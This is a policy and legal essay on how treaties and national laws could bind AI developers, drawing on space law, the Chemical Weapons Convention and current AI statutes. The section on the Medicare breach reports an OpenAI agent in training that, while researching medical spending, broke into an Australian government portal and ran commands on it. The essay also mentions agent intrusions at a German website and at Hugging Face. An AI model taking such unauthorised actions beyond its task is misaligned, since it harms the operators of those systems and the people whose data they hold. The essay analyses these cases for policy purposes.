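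A state that complains about a private satellite therefore does not have to prove that another government controlled the operator. Article VI displaces the general rules of attribution here because a "tailor-made" regime generally prevails over them when the two conflict, as the textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains. Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to read Article VI. The broad reading treats whatever a private operator does as the state's act, while a narrower one holds that the state promises only that its operators will comply with the treaty. On either reading, the state is in breach only if the operator's conduct violates some rule.

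A state can supervise its companies even when they operate abroad. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission. Swarm later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. The Commission could punish the company because it was American, but it had not prevented the launch.

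The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a duty to pay for damage. A state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is a "launching state". It is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not prove fault. It is liable for damage elsewhere, such as in a collision in orbit, only if the victim proves fault. If there are several launching states, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them.

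Canada brought the best-known claim, after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over its northern territories in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing radioactive debris, and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The satellite belonged to the Soviet government, so the case is weak evidence of how readily a state would pay for damage caused by one of its companies.

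An AI version of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would remove the problem of attributing a company's acts to a state and would oblige governments to supervise their developers. It might have to cover development as well as sale, since a company can do harm with a model it has not released. A government that expected to pay for accidents would also have a reason to require insurance, as American law does for licensed launch companies.

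Getting states to accept such a clause would be hard. In 1967 the two leading space powers ran nearly all space activity themselves, so accepting responsibility for private companies added little to their liability. The United States would now be accepting responsibility for a large private industry, and it and China would bear most of the potential liability. Supervision would also be more difficult. A launch is a distinct event that other states can see, whereas an AI agent can contact computers in dozens of countries in an afternoon. And a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer supervise their use, even if its government requires it to.

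### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) calls this an apparent first. Most of the timeline comes from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out in order. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

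The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that there was no evidence it had reached personal information. OpenAI later said that the agent was an internal-only model in training, without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

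OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. It wrote to an email address meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the message nine days after OpenAI sent it.

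No court has applied the rules of state responsibility to the Medicare breach, so any answer to what the United States would owe Australia rests on legal analysis. The closest discussion by an international lawyer is Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). She places the breach among incidents that have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, and warns that later incidents might involve relations between states. She does not accuse the United States of breaking international law.

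On the known facts, the intrusion cannot be attributed to the United States. OpenAI is not an American state organ and was not exercising governmental authority. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. There is also no sign that the US government adopted it afterwards.

The relevant facts would be whether an American agency gave an instruction to enter the portal or controlled that operation. A contract for research on medical spending would probably not be enough. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its government does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Here the agent had a lawful task and chose an unlawful way to do it.

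Even if Australia succeeded on attribution, it would still have to show a breach of international law. It could argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with inherently governmental functions. Van Benthem describes both grounds but notes that lawyers still dispute whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break at all. The agent read settings and left a test file on a statistics server, which weakly supports either ground. The claim would be stronger if the agent had stopped Medicare from paying patients.

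**Due diligence** is the more promising claim under existing law. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the United States clearly has jurisdiction over it. Australia would still have to persuade the US government that due diligence is binding in cyberspace, then show what American officials knew, what they could reasonably have done, and that the harm was serious enough.

The main weakness in a claim over the Medicare breach of 19 June is the difficulty of showing that American officials knew of the danger beforehand. OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring, but the public did not learn of this until September. The better-known break-in at Hugging Face, an American AI company, came in July. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. American officials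 therefore had a serious warning about OpenAI's agents soon after the Medicare breach, and weeks before Australia heard of the breach.

Australia would therefore have a stronger claim over the delay than over the intrusion. If an American agency had learned in August that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian system, Australia could argue from *Corfu Channel* that the United States should have warned it. The tabled documents cover the Australian government and OpenAI, so Australia would need the equivalent emails from the US government.

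Australia and the United States would also dispute causation. internationallaw.blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates the factual question, whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, from the legal one, whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough. OpenAI's response helps Australia with the factual question. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. The United States could have required such monitoring earlier, but it is much less clear whether a reasonable government would have done so before June.

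The damage was also small. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the incident "relatively minor", whereas *Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills* both concern serious or significant harm. Under Article 39 of the Commission's articles, Australia's own negligence could reduce any compensation, and the United States would surely point to the flaw in the portal.

Suppose the United States and Australia had both joined an AI treaty with a clause like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The United States would have had to authorise and supervise OpenAI's work. The clause would have applied to this internal model only if it covered development, not just public releases. Australia could then have asked the United States what supervision it had carried out, without having to find evidence that an official knew about the agent.

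The United States would be in breach if it had not supervised OpenAI, or if the treaty barred AI systems from entering other states' computers without permission. The agent's actions, the wording of the treaty and OpenAI's status as an American company would then matter much more than what the US government knew.

Compensation would depend on how the treaty defined damage. The Liability Convention counts death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property as damage. Copied statistics and a test file hardly fit that definition. Australia's best claim would be for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, which resembles Canada's bill for cleaning up after the Soviet satellite. A treaty on AI would need to list such costs as damage, and probably lost or stolen data too.

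### What responsibility cannot do

All of these claims arise only after something has gone wrong. A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and make reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or formally apologising. The prospect of paying compensation may make governments more careful, but Australia would have had no claim against the United States on 18 June, when OpenAI was training the agent and nobody in the Australian government had heard of it.

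Australia would also struggle to bring a case before the ICJ, which can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's claim, so Australia would need US consent or a treaty that sent disputes to the Court. Nicaragua won its case, but the United States did not pay compensation, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for it in 1991.

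In practice, Australia took its complaint to the company. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Albanese also sought advice on referring the matter to the federal police. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold the intent or knowledge that the relevant offences may require. Prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI or one of its people had that intent or knowledge.

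Porcaro would treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous" under American tort law, so that civil cases would not depend on intent. Courts can make anyone who carries on an ultrahazardous activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they were not negligent. This resembles the Liability Convention's rule for damage on the ground, except that the company would pay instead of its government.

Australia is considering a specific duty on companies to report such incidents. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says laws due from 2027 may require it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. Such a duty would address the 29-day delay between when OpenAI recorded the breach and when it sent its email, but it would not place any duty on the United States.

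For that, a treaty would have to say what each government must require of its developers, such as keeping agents out of other people's systems during training and warning an affected state within a fixed number of days. Without this, Australia could prove every entry in the timeline and still be unable to name an obligation that the United States had clearly broken.

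## How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies what each government must require of the companies on its territory, and OPCW inspectors check compliance. It is the fullest precedent for a treaty that binds states and subjects private firms to inspection. Earlier arms control treaties hardly affected private industry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes the missile plants opened to inspection under the INF Treaty as one of "a few rare exceptions".

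### Which chemicals and plants the treaty covers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a forbidden purpose is a chemical weapon, even if nobody had heard of it when states wrote the treaty. But inspectors can't check the purpose of every chemical, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, that help determine which plants governments must report.

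Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and some of their ingredients. These chemicals have almost no commercial use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a ballpoint ink solvent that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use in bulk to make plastics.

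A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since similar equipment might also make weapons. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full text of the treaty, sets these rules for commercial plants:

| Category | Declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
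| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes at one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

### From treaty to national law

Article VI obliges each party to declare the private plants it covers every year and to let inspectors in. These duties apply whatever the owner's nationality. The Office of Technology Assessment notes, for example, that the US government is responsible for every company on American territory, including the branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms.

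Article VII requires each party to apply the treaty's bans to people and companies on its territory, and to back them with criminal penalties. Each party must extend these penalties to its nationals abroad, but not to its companies abroad. Britain must therefore be able to prosecute a British chemist who makes sarin overseas, but the treaty does not require it to be able to prosecute a British company whose foreign factory does so. The country where the factory stands is responsible for policing it. This gap is small because the treaty has 193 parties, but it would be much larger in an AI treaty with a dozen.

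Each party also has to set up a National Authority, an office that deals with both companies and the OPCW. In its checklist for legislators, the OPCW calls for national laws that make companies and individuals report to this office. India's bill, published by Indian Kanoon, went further and proposed that everyone engaged in relevant activities be required to register.

Most parties have implementing laws, but many of these laws are incomplete. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported such laws by July 2025, and 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures". The OPCW (2019) had earlier put the second figure at 122, so progress has been slow.

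Even the figure of 130 overstates compliance. The initial measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare, and some countries that do have such plants have not reported the extra rules they need. The figures also rely on governments' own reports. Of the 27 parties that had reported no law, only nine answered the OPCW's 2025 request for information.

### A year at one plant

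Suppose a company in Britain uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. That is above the one-tonne threshold for declaring the chemical and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection.

In the autumn, the company enters its plans for the next year in the National Authority's online database. Britain must send these forecasts to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says that Britain sent its forecasts for 2026 on 23 September 2025, more than a month early. If the company later plans an additional use, the government must declare it at least five days before the work starts.

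After New Year, the company declares how much thiodiglycol the site actually used and for what purpose. The declaration also gives the owner, address and building and, if the company sells any of the chemical abroad, lists the countries that receive it. Britain has 90 days from the end of the year to pass this information on.

A newly declared plant of this kind must receive its first inspection within a year. The OPCW chooses an unpredictable date and gives the British government at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the plant. After a briefing, the inspectors may look at the storage areas, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, and the waste. They compare the company's records with its declaration and take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. Their main aim is to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical and that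 no thiodiglycol is missing.

The visit lasts up to four days. Afterwards, Britain and the OPCW normally sign a "facility agreement" that sets out how later inspections of the plant will work, including which parts of the ink company's property the inspectors can enter. Still, the company is not a party to this agreement. Its duty to admit the inspectors comes from Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

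In practice, inspectors usually visit plants in the fourth category, which make unlisted organic chemicals. In 2025 the OPCW inspected three such sites in Britain and took samples at one. It also visited the government's laboratory at Porton Down twice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that every inspection ended without incident or unresolved issues. From 1997 to 2025, British sites in the three commercial categories received 149 inspections.

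### How many plants the inspectors see

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections worldwide in both 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. In the 2010s, roughly 5,000 industrial sites were open to inspection. If the number of sites is still similar, inspectors visit about one in 25 each year, although they return more often to plants that handle riskier chemicals.

The treaty also limits how many inspections one country can receive. For Schedule 3 plants and makers of other organic chemicals combined, the yearly maximum is:

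3 + 5% of the country's declared sites, and never more than 20

About 70 British organisations made declarations in these two categories in 2024. If each had one site, the limit would have been six inspections, which is how many the OPCW carried out. The limit rises with the number of sites until a country has 340, and then stays at 20.

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advisory from 1997, quotes US government estimates of about 1,000 American firms in the Schedule 3 category and 3,000 in the other category. With 20 inspections a year, each firm would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of a visit. This rule shares the burden among countries, but it gives the largest chemical industries the least scrutiny per plant. It would work poorly for AI, because most of the largest computing clusters are in the United States and China.

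Routine inspections also depend on honest declarations. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and promised to declare and destroy its whole programme. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, the OPCW estimated in December 2024 that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in the country.

### Challenge inspections

The treaty reaches undeclared sites through challenge inspections. A party can request one at any place in another party's territory, but it must give the evidence for its suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

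Inspectors can begin by taking air and soil samples around the edge of the site. The accused state must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the treaty took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that governments would not "waste" one on a declared chemical plant that was already open to routine visits. That explains why no state requested one at an ordinary factory, but not why none did in Syria, where the OPCW used other kinds of investigation. A challenge is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

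### How the chemical industry came to support the treaty

American chemical companies did not always support a ban. Some lobbied successfully against US ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam later convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputations.

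The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of US production capacity, began to support a treaty in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the association also expected a better treaty if it helped shape the text, and it knew that opposing the treaty would look bad.

In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra. They included diplomats negotiating the treaty and representatives of companies with about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work for a global ban on chemical weapons. They then set up a forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how factories worked.

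In June 1991 the American chemical industry association and its foreign counterparts asked for broader inspections than the draft convention required. The draft concentrated on plants making chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden more evenly. In return, they wanted procedures that protected companies' business secrets. The negotiators widened the rules, but by less than the associations had proposed. The US government had become worried about inspectors at sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

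*Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) lists the chemical industry's main worries as the cost of compliance, inspections, shutdowns and the loss of confidential information. Two parts of the treaty deal with the last worry.

**Managed access** lets the inspected state hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals, so that the tests do not reveal a secret recipe. They can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that a hidden item has nothing to do with chemical weapons, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

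The Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles the information it receives. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. If an employee leaks a secret, the director-general can punish that person and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secret is leaked has no claim against it.

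In 1993, before any routine inspection had taken place, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the risk of industrial espionage, because spies had many other ways to steal secrets. It also noted that military and intelligence secrets had been a much greater problem in the talks than trade secrets, even though American negotiators often mentioned industry's concerns.

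Trade rules gave companies another reason to want their governments to join the treaty. Since April 2000, the treaty has barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers in most of the world.

### American law and its exceptions

In the United States, the main legal obstacle was the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that companies might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out, causing delays that could embarrass the government. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 with 28 conditions, one of which required search warrants when an owner refused to let inspectors in.

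Congress put the system into law in October 1998. The government must first ask the owner for consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. To get one, they have to show only that the inspection follows the treaty's normal rules for choosing sites, not that anyone has committed a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant. This requires "probable cause", meaning solid grounds to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough.

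In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state must give "the greatest degree of access" while taking account of its constitutional rules on searches, but it may not use those rules to hide a violation.

Two other American exceptions are harder to reconcile with the treaty. The 1998 act lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The act also bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, which weakens outside checks on a disputed result. If every party claimed the same exceptions, challenge inspections would be nearly voluntary.

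The Senate also tried to protect companies from leaks. FindLaw describes a condition under which the United States would withhold funding unless the OPCW waived the immunity of anyone who stole confidential business information.

The United States was late in meeting its obligations. Congress passed the implementing act 18 months after the treaty took effect, and the Commerce Department then took more than a year to write detailed regulations. Routine inspections of American chemical plants did not begin until 2000. An AI treaty could face a similar delay, and AI would change much more in that time than the chemical industry did between 1997 and 2000.

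*Bond v. United States* concerned a different part of the 1998 act, its criminal ban on chemical weapons. A microbiologist had been convicted under the ban for using chemicals against her husband's lover, who suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the federal conviction could not stand, but disagreed about why.

Six justices said Congress had not clearly shown that it wanted the act to cover a local crime that states normally prosecute, so they avoided the constitutional question. The Court had held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that Congress can pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even on matters it could not otherwise regulate. Justices Scalia and Thomas thought the act plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent. Justice Alito also thought it went beyond the government's treaty power.

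*Bond* probably matters little for frontier AI. Companies such as OpenAI sell their services across the country and abroad, so Congress could regulate them under its ordinary power over interstate and foreign commerce, without relying on *Missouri v. Holland*. *Bond* does show that an implementing law should state clearly whom and what it covers.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. From 1995, its parties negotiated a protocol to add declarations, random visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. The chairman produced a full draft in the spring of 2001. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

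The American drug industry had a part in this. Its trade association opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only where there was evidence of a violation. Drug companies had more to fear from inspectors than most chemical companies did, because a firm might spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine, and a thief could grow as much of it as he liked from a tiny sample.

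But industry does not deserve most of the blame. The draft protocol already let the host state decide how much inspectors saw on random visits, partly to meet companies' concerns. The US government also doubted whether inspectors could tell a weapons programme from ordinary biology, and it had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on defence against germ weapons, including a small germ factory that officials had built from commercially available parts. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, but Western governments refused.

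Chemical companies helped design inspections they could tolerate, and governments wanted the treaty enough to accept some risk to their own secrets. In the biological talks, the leading power wanted neither the inspections nor the treaty.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council took a different approach in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which orders every state to pass and enforce laws against private people and groups that make, acquire or trade in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports and protect dangerous materials. Because the Council used its power to bind all UN members, the resolution covers even the four states that NTI lists as outside the CWC.

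The resolution followed the exposure of a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. A private company in Malaysia had made the parts, and Malaysian police later said the company had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia passed a broad law on exports of sensitive goods in 2010, six years after the resolution.

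A Security Council committee, helped by a group of experts, reviews the reports that states send in. Neither the committee nor the experts have the right to enter a factory. The committee can see that a country has passed a law, but it may not know whether anyone enforces it.

For AI, a resolution of this kind would be quicker than a treaty, because it needs only nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no ratifications. But the United States and China are permanent members, and either could veto it. The Council might therefore be a way to bring in other countries after those two had agreed, but it could not impose rules on either of them without their consent.

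### Would the same design work for AI?

The CWC works partly because inspectors know what to look for. They can test a sample for thiodiglycol and weigh the contents of a tank. There is no equally reliable test for dangerous abilities in AI, and two evaluators can get different results from the same model if they prompt it differently. An AI treaty could instead list something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. The CWC's fourth category similarly covers plants that make 200 tonnes of an ordinary chemical, because that output shows they have equipment useful for making weapons, even if it isn't suspicious in itself.

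Any such list in an AI treaty would need frequent updates. Attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but the convention's schedules did not cover Novichok agents until June 2020. In the meantime, the convention's broad ban on chemical weapons applied to them. An AI treaty would need a similarly broad rule to cover whatever its list had missed, and people able to judge whether that rule prohibited a new model.

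Data centres for the largest AI training runs should be easier to locate than chemical plants, because they are huge, use a great deal of electricity and are far fewer in number. But while inspectors may find traces of nerve agent in the pipes of a factory that made it, a data centre that has finished a forbidden training run can start serving ordinary customers the next day. Unless someone kept reliable records, there would be nothing left to find, and the model may already be running in another country.

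A British ink company loses no business by promising not to make mustard gas. An AI company's position would depend on what the treaty banned. A ban on building models to help people make weapons would not affect its main business, and the company might welcome a rule that also bound its rivals. But the chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor guide to how AI companies would react to a cap on their main product.

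The drug companies may be a better guide to how AI companies would feel about inspectors. A model's weights are like a valuable microbe because a thief needs only one copy. Managed access might help, since inspectors could run agreed tests on a model without taking a copy. AI companies would still want to know who would pay if a copy leaked, which the Confidentiality Annex covers poorly for chemical companies.

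Trade rules could supply some of the missing incentive. If members of an AI treaty sold advanced chips only to one another, a company would have a strong reason to want its government to join. The threat of being cut off would be weaker against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, although those companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the chips.

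## National laws that could put an AI treaty into effect

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to private factories through national laws that its member states must pass. The first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, gives governments much more choice. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

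### A choice about private companies

Each party must apply all of the Framework Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that screens benefit claims for a ministry. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) sets a looser duty to "address risks and impacts". Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The main obligations cover matters such as transparency, privacy, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated.

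The second option can require very little of a government. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) insists that the duty is binding but accepts that a party may not need new legislation and can use administrative or voluntary measures. A government could arguably comply by persuading companies to adopt a code of conduct.

This wording is a compromise. At a negotiating session in January 2024, the United States led a group that wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country opted its companies in. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the group included Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain, and threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country opted them out. The final text has no default, so every party has to choose.

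Critics thought the compromise was too weak. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called separate treatment for the private sector "a significant loophole" because private firms develop and deploy many AI systems. It urged member states to apply the whole convention to companies.

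When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act, its main law on AI. The declaration appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" but did not name any. Norway chose to apply those chapters in full, but it did not name a law either.

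According to EU Monitor, the EU's decision on joining the convention implements it "exclusively" through the AI Act, which became law in 2024, and other relevant EU law. This choice is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the act and see whether officials enforce it. But the declaration probably adds little to what European companies already had to do.

The convention also barely covers frontier models in development. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model far more capable than anything on sale, and the convention might not apply until release. The convention excludes national defence as well, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

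The convention is not in force either. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which doesn't count towards the three because it is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database still showed no other ratifications in October 2026. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

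The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and China has not signed it. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the treaty's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

### What a treaty on frontier AI would require

A treaty that limited frontier AI would need much more precise national laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of such a treaty. It sets out in writing the plan that Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has presented elsewhere. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's researchers expect that it would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods.

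Article I of the MIRI draft obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft limits the amount of computing used in training, measured in operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

Training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and companies could carry out smaller ones freely. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are low, since by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴.

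The draft lets private owners keep their chips. A company could keep its data centre and continue running its old models there, as long as inspectors could check how the chips were being used. But any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Suppose a company wants to train a new language model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ operations. That is half the legal maximum and about a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. The company might hope to escape attention by using 16 H100s in a back room. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips average half their top speed, which is realistic but optimistic, the run would take:

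5 × 10²³ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

With 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, the training run would take about one year. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the same run would take 28 hours. Secret training would therefore still be possible under the limit on unmonitored chips, but it would be so slow that a company with competitors would almost certainly use a monitored facility.

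The company's government would need a law with six parts:

1. A definition of a training run, with a way of counting operations. It should also stop a company from splitting one large run into several small ones.
2. A duty to report the run before it starts. The MIRI draft asks for all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the operations.
3. An authority that can refuse permission. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, so the law would have to forbid the company to start without them.
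4. A penalty large enough to deter a rich company.
5. A right for inspectors, including foreign ones, to see the code and data and to obtain copies of the model during training.
6. A way to report to the treaty's technical body, including permission for the government to pass on the company's confidential information.

The MIRI draft covers the fourth part more fully for banned research into better AI methods than for training runs. For the research, Article IX requires each party to create or empower an agency, set penalties and change its statutes where necessary. For training runs, Article IV requires each party to ban those above the limit but does not specify penalties, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires criminal ones.

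Article IV would also change American law so that a Chinese official in an American data centre could stop an American company from training a model. An American official could do the same in China. Scher and colleagues admit that neither country currently has the political will for such an agreement.

### How existing laws compare

The EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and three American state laws contain some of the six parts. Of the state laws, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

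| What the treaty needs | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition based on computing | Yes, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations in California and New York | No |
| Report before training | Sometimes, above 10²⁵ operations | No | No |
| Approval before training | No | No | No, but regulators screen chatbots before public launch |
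| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York | Yes, under several laws |
| Access for inspectors | EU officials can evaluate models | Independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Chinese regulators only |
| Report to a treaty body | No | No | No |

If the company in the example were in Paris, the AI Act would apply to its model but hardly to its training run. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, images or video. The company would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties begin when it puts the model on the EU market, so it would not have to tell anyone about the run beforehand.

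The rules become stricter above 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the size of the run in the example. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The company must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book their computing well in advance, so this notice could arrive before training has finished, but it gives the Commission no power to forbid the run.

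Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. Companies with models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

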